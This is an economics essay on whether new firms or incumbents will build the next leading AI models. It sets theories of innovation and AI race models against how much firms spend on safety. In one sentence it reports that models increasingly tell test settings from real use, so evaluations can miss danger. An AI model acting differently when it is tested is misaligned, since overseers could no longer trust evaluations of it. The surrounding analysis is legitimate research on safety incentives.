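# Entrants, incumbents and safety investment in frontier AI development

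## The firms, the terms and the two questions

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them. Most risk management in the field remains voluntary, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, so these companies also decide how much testing and restraint a new model needs.

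Will the next generation of leading models come from new firms or from established ones? Does the way established developers respond to challengers predict how much they invest in safety? *Safety investment* here means the staff, compute, money and testing time that a developer devotes to reducing harm from its models, and the releases it delays or forgoes for the same purpose.

The answer to one question bears on the other. Write p for the chance that an *entrant*, a developer that has not yet had a leading model, builds the next one. Write E for the safety investment to expect from that entrant, and I(p) for what to expect from an incumbent, which may itself depend on how strong a threat the incumbent faces. The expected safety investment of the next leader is then

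S(p) = pE + (1 − p)I(p),

and a small rise in p changes it by (E − I(p)) + (1 − p)I′(p). The difference E − I(p) is the gap between the two kinds of firm. If they treat safety alike, it vanishes. What remains is the incumbent's reaction to the threat, and that can matter even when the gap is zero. Suppose an incumbent spends 10 units on safety when p is 0.1 and cuts to 8 when p rises to 0.3, while an entrant would spend 10 throughout. Expected safety investment falls from 10 to 8.6, although the entrant is no more careless than a comfortable incumbent.

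Those numbers are invented, and even the sign of I′(p) is uncertain. A threatened leader might start *racing*, which means developing capability at full speed, to secure a *first-mover advantage*, the extra profit or market share from deploying before rivals. It might invest early to stop a rival from getting there first (*pre-emption*). Or it might hesitate, because a new product would displace profits it already earns (the *replacement effect*). A leader with a wide margin has more room for *pacing*, which means holding capability back so that safety work can keep up, but it may not do so.

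At least one developer, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has acknowledged the trade-off. Its 2026 prospectus told investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that do not bind themselves in the same way, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also conceded that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Companies write risk disclosures partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is good evidence that Anthropic sees a trade-off but poor evidence of its size. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company will not slow its pace alone and wants the rest of the industry to move with it. If he is right, Anthropic's restraint depends on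 what its rivals do as well as on its own convictions.

### How developers make a frontier model

Bengio and colleagues divide AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean very large amounts of text, images and other data. In *pre-training* they run this data through a neural network, a web of simple processing units, and adjust the strength of the connections whenever the network's output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In *post-training* they refine the model with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They alternate this refinement with tests until the model meets their specification. They then add an interface, tools and filters, deploy the system and monitor it in use. Some developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify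 the model, known as an *open-weight model*.

Developers can do safety work at every stage. They can remove dangerous material from the data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, test it for dangerous abilities, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for misuse after release. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which of these tests and safeguards apply as its models become more capable. Developers can also deploy a model internally, with only their own staff as users, so a model may do real work before its public release.

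*Compute* is the processing capacity used to train and run models. The same chips serve research, training and paying customers, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry. A developer that assigns chips to safety tests therefore cannot use them for its next model at the same time. Compute is also the most expensive of the *complementary assets*, the things a firm needs besides the invention itself to profit from it. Others include data, customers and distribution.

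### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of scored tasks, stops being useful for showing who is ahead once every strong model gets nearly full marks. To get a measure that lasts longer than any one benchmark, Epoch AI combines 41 of them into a single capability score for each model, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI).

For each benchmark Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's capability to its expected score. In simplified form,

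expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is 0.2, a model 10 points above the difficulty scores about 88%, and models 30 and 40 points above it both score more than 99%, so an easy benchmark cannot tell those two apart. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. Epoch estimates everything jointly from cases where several models took the same tests.

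Epoch AI's index has an arbitrary scale, set so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete in about half of its attempts.

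Epoch acknowledges several weaknesses in the index. Scores move a little whenever it adds data, even for models whose results have not changed. Some inputs come from developers, who may pick flattering results, though Epoch also runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards. Developers can tune a model to the benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. A highly specialised model can score low despite excelling at its speciality. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, and some DeepMind researchers helped to write it. Epoch holds full rights over the index and publishes the code, so outsiders can check whether the method favours anyone.

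A *frontier capability tier* is the group of models at or near the best general capability score at a given time. A new tier begins when a model clearly exceeds that group. The *leader* is the developer ahead at a given time, and a *follower* is any developer behind it.

### Two senses of "incumbent"

Ask whether entrants win in AI and the answer flips with the meaning of one word.

Google was the incumbent in the ordinary business sense. It is an *established firm*, a company with a large business that predates its frontier models, and it had money, data and researchers long before its challengers existed. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and others launched OpenAI in 2015. According to The Indian Express, Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 over its approach to safety and started Anthropic a year later with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues. Both start-ups reached the frontier,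 so entrants in this sense have done very well.

A young company can still be a *frontier incumbent*, meaning a developer that already had a model in the leading group before the tier in question. OpenAI and Anthropic have both met that description for some time. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a rival to the ECI, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Going by company age, five-year-old Anthropic was a newcomer beating a giant, but both companies were already frontier incumbents, so no entrant was involved.

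The frontier count also makes entrant wins rare by construction. A developer can win as an entrant only once, and every later tier it leads counts as an incumbent win. A long run of incumbent wins can therefore occur in a field that newcomers built, and it does not prove that new entrants can no longer win.

Today's entrants are mostly *neolabs*, research-first start-ups dating from about 2024 or later, usually founded by researchers from leading laboratories and funded before they have a product. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counts more than 40 of them, with $40 billion raised over three years, and calls OpenAI and Anthropic "the existence proofs" for the idea. Radical invests in neolabs, and its argument blurs the difference between overtaking an established firm, which OpenAI and Anthropic showed a start-up can do, and overtaking an OpenAI or Anthropic of the present size,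 which neither had to do. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, this one incumbent would spend the equivalent of the neolabs' entire three-year funding in about a year.

### The developers in December 2026

The table lists the main developers and a few of the best-known neolabs. Its compute entries for the five American companies at the top are based largely on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch's estimates do not yet cover the Chinese developers or the neolabs.

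| Developer (models) | Founded | Type | Main source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT) | 2015 | Frontier incumbent; began as a start-up | Rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 2021 | Frontier incumbent; began as a start-up | Rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google; since 2026 also from SpaceXAI and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini) | DeepMind 2010; part of Google since 2014 | Established firm and frontier incumbent | Google's own fleet |
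| Meta Superintelligence Labs (Muse) | Meta 2004; the lab 2025 | Established firm | Meta's own fleet, plus some rented capacity |
| SpaceXAI (Grok) | 2023, as xAI | Start-up by origin, now inside SpaceX | Parent company's fleet |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 1999 | Established firm | Its own cloud business |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Entrant | No Epoch estimate |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | 2023 | Entrant | No Epoch estimate |
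| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Neolab | No Epoch estimate |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Public launch 2025 | Neolab | No Epoch estimate |
| Discovery Loop | 2026 | Neolab | No Epoch estimate |

Some of these labels are debatable. Whether Meta, SpaceXAI or DeepSeek ever belonged to the leading group depends on how strictly one reads "at or near the best".

In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in between, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic also completed its stock-market listing that month at $83 a share, in an offering of about $93.5 billion, and sold roughly $26 billion more in shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to the Japanese newsletter FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026). On 2 December, Discovery Loop,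 co-founded by former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean, closed a $1.2 billion first funding round. CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* reports that Google's parent, Alphabet, took part.

So Google holds shares in a frontier incumbent that competes with it and in a neolab that may become a competitor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, with Google alone holding about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the compute they use. Anthropic has agreed to pay its rival SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for capacity over terms that extend into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). It has also warned investors that cloud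 providers might favour their own models in pricing or access to capacity, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. An established firm can therefore lose a tier and still earn money from the winner, which may soften its response to a challenger. It can also disadvantage a challenger in ways that capability scores would not measure.

### What counts as leading, and as investing in safety

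For the first question, a developer leads a tier if its model opens it; joining later counts for less. It is hard to judge whether one model "clearly exceeds" another. ECI scores shift when Epoch refits them, so a gap of about a point is not conclusive, and different tests favour different models. In Anthropic's own results for Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon led on one benchmark, AutomationBench, by 53.9% to 51.4%. A week later OpenAI claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 on another benchmark, under conditions that OpenAI chose.

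Public scores also miss models that the public cannot test. Epoch scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, and a developer that uses a new system only in-house need not publish any. Outsiders can therefore date a lead only in released models. A developer might hold the overall lead for months before a release shows it, or lose it without outsiders noticing.

Safety investment is even harder to observe. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database built from company statements and press reports, covers revenue, funding, staff, compute spending and usage, but has no category for safety. Even its staff totals are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's include support workers whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. To find the share of employees or chips that each developer devotes to safety, a researcher would have to rely on what the developer chooses to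 disclose.

Outsiders can sometimes see when a firm has given up speed. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The delay was a real sacrifice, and it became public because the company was selling shares. OpenAI plans to postpone its own listing until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and does not yet face the same disclosure duties. A comparison of the two firms based on such evidence would therefore partly reflect which one had to file.

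Restrictions on use are no easier to interpret. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, which may be caution, a sensible way to sell a specialised product, or both. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than its predecessor. On its own, that figure could reflect better safeguards or looser ones. Tests have a similar problem. Models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report, and a developer can spend heavily on evaluations that miss the danger.

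Comparing the two kinds of firm can also mislead. Anthropic grew out of a dispute about safety, and Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence after a failed attempt to remove Altman that reportedly stemmed from similar concerns. Anthropic's legal form reflects its origins. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects and a stated public purpose, and a trust without a financial stake generally elects a majority of its board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If Anthropic invests more in safety than a rival does, its founders' motives may explain the difference better than its position at the frontier. With so few developers to compare, these two explanations are hard to separate.

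## Economic theory of who leads a new generation of technology

Frontier AI has only a handful of developers to compare, so this section relies on theory for some of what data could show in a larger industry. Economists and management scholars have argued for more than sixty years about whether newcomers or market leaders are more likely to introduce the next generation of a technology. They disagree largely because they start from different assumptions, several of which readers can check against frontier AI.

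*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this literature (Gilbert, 2006), defines a firm's incentive to innovate as the profit it can earn if it invests in research minus the profit it would earn if it did not. Most of the difficulty comes from the second amount. Suppose an incumbent is the only seller of an old product and earns 10 from it. If it alone also had the new product, it would earn 16. If an entrant got the new product instead, the entrant would earn 9 and the incumbent, left with the old one, would earn 2.

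### Arrow's replacement effect

The replacement effect, which Kenneth Arrow described in 1962, concerns a monopolist that nobody can challenge. If this firm would earn a profit of 16 with the new product but still earn 10 without it, the product adds only 6. An outsider has no existing profit to lose, so it gains the full 9 that it would earn from the product. The outsider therefore has more reason to invest, although it would earn less from the product than the monopolist would.

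Arrow analysed a cheaper process for making the same product, assuming a single successful inventor with permanent exclusive rights. New products are harder to analyse, because an incumbent can sell the old and new versions side by side and charge its keenest customers more for the better one. Gilbert describes a model by Greenstein and Ramey in which the monopolist has the stronger incentive for this reason. In the example, if selling both versions brought the incumbent 20 instead of 16, its gain would be 10, more than the entrant's 9, even without a threat of entry. AI developers commonly sell several models at different prices, so Arrow's ranking may not hold for them.

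### Pre-emption, and what it needs

Arrow's monopolist keeps earning 10 if it doesn't innovate. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. In their model, an incumbent and an entrant compete for a patent on the new product by spending on research, and whoever spends more is certain to get it. If the incumbent loses, it has to compete with the entrant and earns 2, so winning is worth 16 − 2 = 14 to the incumbent but only 9 to the entrant. The incumbent can win by spending slightly more than 9, which leaves it with almost 7. It would prefer to keep earning 10 without innovating, but then the entrant would win the patent and the incumbent would earn only 2.

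The incumbent wins because competition lowers total profit. Two rival firms would earn 9 + 2 = 11 between them, while one firm with both products would earn 16. The difference of 5 is the gap between 14 and 9. Delbono and Lambertini (2022), in *Innovation and the persistence of monopoly under diseconomies of scope or scale*, quote the original condition that the monopolist outspends its rival whenever entry would reduce total profits below the joint maximum. An incumbent may even buy the patent and leave it unused. That would not work in this example, because an incumbent that shelved the new product would earn only 10, less than the 11 the two rivals would earn together.

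Delbono and Lambertini also show how easily the result can reverse. Suppose that running both products together costs the incumbent an extra 6, perhaps because they compete for the same staff or chips. Its profit of 16 falls to 10, winning is worth only 8, and the entrant outbids it with 9. Any extra cost above 5 lets the entrant win, even though the research is no less certain than before.

The outcome also changes if firms can sell patent rights. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, argues that the more efficient entrant then always wins the race. In the example, the entrant could develop the product and sell it to the incumbent for any price between 9 and 14, leaving both better off. Stakes such as Alphabet's in Discovery Loop make a similar deal easy to imagine in AI, and a takeover just before release would make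 it hard to say whether an entrant or an incumbent had won.

Gilbert, who helped prove the original result, acknowledges that it depends on several strong assumptions. The bigger spender must be nearly certain to win. The patent must exclude everyone except the owner of the old product, and there must be no other way to enter the market. The entrant must be unable to bargain with the incumbent over the rights, and the incumbent must face no competition in the old product.

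Frontier AI fits none of these conditions well. Large budgets do not guarantee a better model, rivals can build comparable systems without infringing a decisive patent, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already compete with one another. This competition matters a good deal because, unlike a monopolist, an incumbent that keeps an entrant out would bear the full cost of protecting its two rivals' profits as well as its own. Gilbert cites work by Vickers in which a newcomer outbids the existing firms when several of them compete and the improvement is small.

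### Uncertain timing and obsolete products

Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, challenged the assumption that spending buys certain success. In her model, as Gilbert sets it out, research raises a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment. The probability that it has succeeded by time t is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−ht),

where the success rate h rises with spending. The incumbent may lose its old profit to a rival, but it may also go on earning it for years because nobody has succeeded yet. By hurrying, it risks ending its own good times early.

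A one-period simplification makes the trade-off visible. Let q be the chance that the entrant succeeds if the incumbent does not. An incumbent that fails then expects 2q + 10(1 − q), so success is worth

16 − [2q + 10(1 − q)] = 6 + 8q.

An entrant that fails gets nothing regardless of who else succeeds, so success is always worth 9 to it. The incumbent has the stronger incentive when q exceeds 3/8. Arrow analyzed the case where q = 0, and Gilbert and Newbery analyzed the case where q = 1.

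Now suppose the new product completely replaces the old one, so the firm that has it earns 16 and the other earns nothing. Economists call such an innovation *drastic*, meaning that the old product no longer limits what the winner can charge. Success is worth 16 to the entrant and 16 − 10(1 − q) = 6 + 10q to the incumbent.

| Chance q that the entrant succeeds if the incumbent fails | Incumbent's gain, old product survives | Entrant's gain, old product survives | Incumbent's gain, old product wiped out | Entrant's gain, old product wiped out |
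|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| 1 | 14 | 9 | 16 | 16 |

If a new technology makes the old product worthless, the entrant has more to gain from developing it than the incumbent does, unless the entrant is certain to succeed, in which case they have the same amount to gain. If the old product keeps some of its value, who has more to gain depends on the size of the threat from the entrant as well as on how uncertain its success is.

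Reinganum concludes in her abstract, without qualification, that the incumbent invests less than the challenger and wins the patent less than half the time. Gilbert explains that this result holds for drastic innovations and for some that are nearly drastic, but can fail when the old product remains a close substitute. He reports that it is easy to construct plausible numerical examples in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the entrant's rate. Delbono and Lambertini show that, in cost-cutting research, if each further unit costs more to make than the last, a cheaper process never drives the old one out completely, and the incumbent wins the contest when research is certain to succeed.

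In the table's terms, a new tier of frontier AI seldom makes everything before it worthless, because customers can keep an older or smaller model for routine work if it is cheaper. Each developer also seems to face a large threat from rivals. A developer that had held back during November's cluster of flagship releases to protect its existing sales would probably have lost many of them anyway, and it would matter little to that developer whether its customers left for an entrant or another incumbent. On these assumptions, the replacement effect is a weak reason to expect the present leaders to hesitate.

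Google may have had more reason to hold back a chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google earned its money from search advertising, which a chatbot might displace, and no competitor was yet taking that revenue. Once a popular rival chatbot existed, holding back no longer protected much of it.

In the expression 6 + 8q, the incumbent's reward for reaching the new technology first grows with the threat from the entrant, so on this reasoning a stronger entrant makes the incumbent work faster. The calculation leaves out safety, so it does not show whether the incumbent would gain that speed by doing less safety work.

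### When earlier work gives a firm a lead

In Reinganum's model, a firm that has done research for a decade is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than a newcomer that spends the same amount today. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that such a contest is not really a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead.

If past work counts and the outcome is certain, a tiny lead can be decisive. The follower gives up because it sees that the leader can always respond in time, and the leader then proceeds as if it had no rival. Gilbert compares the leader to a sailing boat that needs no extra sail as long as it can stop the others from overtaking. Luck weakens this effect because a follower may catch up or leap ahead, though in many of the models the leader is still more likely to win.

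Simulations by Doraszelski, which Gilbert reviews, show that even this result does not always hold. A leader's accumulated knowledge keeps producing discoveries, so the leader can reduce its spending while the follower spends heavily to catch up. If each addition to knowledge helps less than the one before, the follower always spends more than the leader. If each addition helps more, the leader has good reason to keep adding to its knowledge, although the follower still tries to catch up once it knows enough.

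AI developers clearly learn from earlier training runs, but it is much less clear whether that experience has diminishing returns. The economic models lead to opposite conclusions depending on whether it does. The models also assume that knowledge stays within each firm, but AI researchers change employers and take much of it with them.

### Old routines and new arrangements

In the theories discussed so far, every firm knows what the new technology requires and only has to decide how much to spend on it. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark questioned this assumption in their 1990 work on *architectural innovation*, which drew on the history of chipmaking equipment. They distinguished knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how those components fit together. An innovation can change how the components fit together while leaving the components themselves almost unchanged.

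Henderson and Clark illustrate this with a company that makes large ceiling fans when the portable fan is introduced. The company knows blades and motors, but not how to size and house them for a portable fan or how they will affect one another there. Its departments, and the questions its engineers habitually ask each other, developed around the ceiling fan. Those habits save time as long as the parts fit together in the same way. When the arrangement changes, engineers keep solving the old problems and mistake the new product for a small variation on what they already make. The company may spend as much as an entrant and get less for its money.

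In this theory, "architecture" means the arrangement of the whole product, not just the layout of a neural network. Developers currently train a model, test it and then deploy it. If the next tier depended on models that keep learning from their work after deployment, training, testing and customer operations would no longer be separate stages. A company with a separate team and timetable for each might adapt badly, while a neolab could organise itself around the new arrangement from the start.

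This advantage is easy to overstate. Neolab founders may bring the old habits from the laboratories they left. OpenAI and Anthropic are also young, so they have had far less time to develop fixed habits than the manufacturers Henderson and Clark studied.

Google's researchers created the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, in 2017, as Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj recount in *Old Moats for New Models*, yet OpenAI used it to build the first hugely popular chatbot. This fits Henderson and Clark's theory, since Google had the component but a rival found the product. It fits Arrow's theory just as well, since Google had search profits to protect. Separating the two explanations would require knowing what Google spent on chatbots and what it got in return. Arrow's theory implies that Google spent too little, while Henderson and Clark's implies that it may have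 spent plenty on the wrong problems.

### Are frontier models disruptive?

Clayton Christensen made the term "disruptive" famous with *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). He used it for a product that starts out worse by the standards of an industry's main customers, but appeals to people at the bottom of the market, who will accept less for a lower price, or to people who bought nothing before. This is narrower than the common usage, which often covers any startling new technology. The incumbent sensibly listens to its best customers, who do not want the inferior product, and invests in improving the one they do want. Meanwhile, the entrant improves its product until it is good enough for the main customers, and they switch.

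Christensen contrasted disruptive innovation with *sustaining* innovation, which gives existing customers a better version of what they already value. He found that incumbents usually beat entrants at sustaining innovation, even when the technology is radically new, because they have the resources and the motive to pursue it. He also objected to loose use of his theory. In 2015 he and two co-authors argued that Uber was not disruptive, partly because it had begun with people who already took taxis.

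By Christensen's definition, a model that opens a new frontier tier is initially a sustaining innovation relative to other frontier models, not a disruptive one. It has to exceed the leading group on general capability, which is what the most demanding customers pay for, and it often enters at the top of the market. Christensen found that incumbents usually win at sustaining innovations, so his theory suggests that an incumbent, rather than a neolab, will build the next leading model.

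Whether a product is disruptive depends on the incumbent it is compared with, because a product can disrupt one industry while competing at the top of another. Early ChatGPT looks more like a disruptive product when compared with a search engine. It was unreliable on facts, which search users care about, but people used it for drafting and other jobs that a search engine did not do.

Cheap and open-weight models fit the definition best. Azoulay and colleagues quote a Google memo, leaked in May 2023, which warned that open-source developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. This is close to Christensen's story, seen from the incumbent's side. Azoulay and colleagues doubted the memo's conclusion, citing a comparison of more than 200 open models with six leading closed ones on logic puzzles, in which the best closed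 models were well ahead. Those results date from 2024 and are weak evidence of today's gap. An entrant could still earn money from cheap models, improve them for several years and eventually open a tier.

For entrants to displace the leaders in the way Christensen describes, the leaders would have to neglect the bottom of the market. So far they have kept selling small, inexpensive models, which makes them much harder to disrupt. Google's memo suggests that at least some of its staff saw the danger early.

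### Who controls the complementary assets

In David Teece's 1986 theory, the firm that profits from an innovation can be different from the one that made it. As Azoulay and colleagues summarise the theory, who profits depends on *appropriability*, meaning how well the innovator can keep others from using its knowledge, and on who controls the complementary assets. If the knowledge spreads but the assets are scarce and specialised, the owners of the assets can take most of the profit. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of synthetic insulin, where Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate more than two decades after the formulation patents expired.

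They apply this to foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can build on) and argue that neither patents nor secrecy will keep entrants out for long. Patents are weak because examination is slow, much machine-learning research may count as an abstract idea, and the basic transformer design was public from the start. Secrecy works better for now, because developers can hide their data, training methods and trained parameters, and much of the skill is craft knowledge not found in textbooks. But staff move between companies, and secrets leak.

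Azoulay and colleagues' main evidence is the 2023 leak of Meta's Llama model. About a week after Meta began taking requests for access, someone put the model's parameters online. Within a month, outsiders had produced many improved variants. By the end of that year, 30% of new language models from start-ups and academic groups descended from Llama. The leak shows how hard it is to contain a released model. It is weaker evidence about the frontier, because a copy of a finished model lets people adapt it but does not give them the means to train a better one. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the leak did not stop people from adopting the leading closed models.

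Azoulay and colleagues think control over six assets will keep entrants out. Developers need compute to train a model and more capacity to serve it to customers. They also need large amounts of non-public data. A big user base may supply feedback that improves the model and attracts more users, though Azoulay and colleagues consider it too early to be sure. Benchmarks are another asset, because whoever designs an influential test helps decide what counts as good performance.

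The remaining asset is safety and governance. Incumbents that have already built testing and oversight systems can work more efficiently and may have more credibility with regulators and the public, so strict legal requirements could strengthen their lead. Azoulay and colleagues compare this with European privacy law, after which the market for web services became more concentrated. If they are right, an incumbent has a commercial motive to invest in safety when challengers are catching up. The same motive could lead it to choose visible procedures that are expensive to copy instead of work that reduces harm.

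OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier on rented compute. Lack of compute blocks an entrant only if the owners refuse to deal or charge more than the entrant's investors will pay. Teece's theory is consistent with this, because it allows an innovator to bargain for assets it lacks. It also predicts that the owners of those assets will take a good part of the profit. The theory is therefore better at predicting who will profit from frontier AI than who will build the best model.

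Azoulay and colleagues also accept that today's leaders could be displaced. Cheaper training methods could make their assets less valuable. The decisive asset may also not have appeared yet, in which case they still expect a few firms to dominate, but perhaps firms that did not exist in 2024. A large company might also choose openness to weaken its rivals, as Meta then seemed to be doing, though they thought this would mostly help firms that build applications. The exception for unknown assets is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because an incumbent's win can be attributed to existing assets and an entrant's to a new one. To avoid this, a forecaster has to name the decisive assets before the next tier opens.

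### Predictions for the next tier

Several of these theories predict that an incumbent will win, but for different reasons, so knowing who won is not enough to tell which theory is right. Spending, research results and how the leading firm got ahead are more informative. The table gives each theory's prediction for frontier AI and an observation that would count against it.

| Theory | Prediction for the next tier | What would count against it |
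|---|---|---|
| Arrow's replacement effect | Incumbents without close rivals hold back, and an entrant opens the tier | An incumbent with a safe lead quickly replaces its own most profitable model |
| Gilbert and Newbery's pre-emption | An incumbent opens it after raising its spending in response to a challenger | Incumbents spend no more when a well-funded entrant comes close |
| Reinganum's uncertain race | Entrants try harder than incumbents if new models make old ones nearly worthless | Old models lose their customers at once, yet incumbents still invest more than entrants |
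| Henderson and Clark's architectural innovation | An incumbent opens it by improving present methods; an entrant has the edge if the parts must fit together in a new way | An incumbent changes the whole arrangement and gets as much from its research money as entrants do |
| Christensen's disruptive innovation | An incumbent opens it, while entrants gain ground first in cheaper or neglected uses | An entrant opens it with its first product, aimed at the most demanding customers |
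| Teece's complementary assets, as Azoulay and colleagues apply them | An incumbent opens it, or an entrant that has struck a deal with the owners of key assets | An entrant opens it with little compute, no special data and few users |

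## Models of rivalry, entry and safety spending

Models of patent races leave out safety, but since 2013 economists and safety researchers have built models in which firms have to choose between speed and safety. Most of these models include an externality, in that a firm bears the full burden of its own caution while much of the benefit goes to others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, private firms have even less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

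### A race among N firms

The following example is an illustration and comes from none of the published models. N identical firms compete for a prize worth 1. Firm i puts a share s_i of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is its speed divided by the total speed of all firms, S. If it wins, it causes a disaster with probability d·s_i, where d measures how dangerous the technology is, and a disaster destroys the prize. The firm's expected payoff is therefore

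(s_i/S)(1 − d·s_i).

Suppose firm i speeds up slightly while its rivals stay as they are. Its chance of winning rises at the rate (S − s_i)/S², and a win is worth 1 − d·s_i, the probability that it is safe. But the firm also makes its own victory more dangerous at the rate d, which matters in the fraction s_i/S of cases in which it wins. It stops speeding up when the gain equals the loss:

[(S − s_i)/S²](1 − d·s_i) = d·s_i/S.

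Now look for an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no firm would want to change on its own. Since the firms are identical, let them all choose the same s, so that S = Ns. The condition becomes

(N − 1)(1 − ds)/(N²s) = d/N.

Multiplying both sides by N²s gives (N − 1)(1 − ds) = dNs, and therefore

s = (N − 1)/(d(2N − 1)).

The winner causes a disaster with probability ds = (N − 1)/(2N − 1). That is 33% with two firms, 40% with three and 44% with five.

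The resulting risk does not depend on the danger d. If the technology becomes twice as dangerous, firms put half as much into speed and the risk stays the same, as long as d is large enough to keep s below 1. Racing also gains the firms nothing as a group. With two firms, each wins half the time, as it would if both moved very slowly, but its expected payoff is 1/3 instead of almost 1/2.

Each new entrant raises the risk, but by less than the one before. A third firm adds about 7 percentage points, while going from five firms to a hundred adds only about 5. With d = 1, the third firm's entry leads the two incumbents to cut the safety share of their resources from 67% to 60%. The entrant is as careful as the incumbents, so all the added risk comes from how firms react to another rival.

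This model assumes that customers don't care about safety, that a close second place earns nothing, and that a losing firm doesn't care whether the winner causes a disaster. The published models change these assumptions, and some give quite different results.

### What rivals know about one another

Much of the later work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. The winning team causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

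Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, the lower safety reduces its chance of avoiding disaster by ε. The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en) and the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, the teams take no risk.

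Armstrong and his co-authors derived similar formulas for teams that know more. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Risk rises with the number of teams in every row of the table. It also rises as teams know more about capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. If capabilities are public, a leader will cut corners on safety to stay ahead of a close rival, but can be safe when its lead is wide.

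Extra teams can lower the risk rather than raise it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

The result on information does not hold in general. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cite a later model in which revealing capabilities usually lowers the risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. That condition is hard to meet in frontier AI, because a careless developer with too little compute would still lose.

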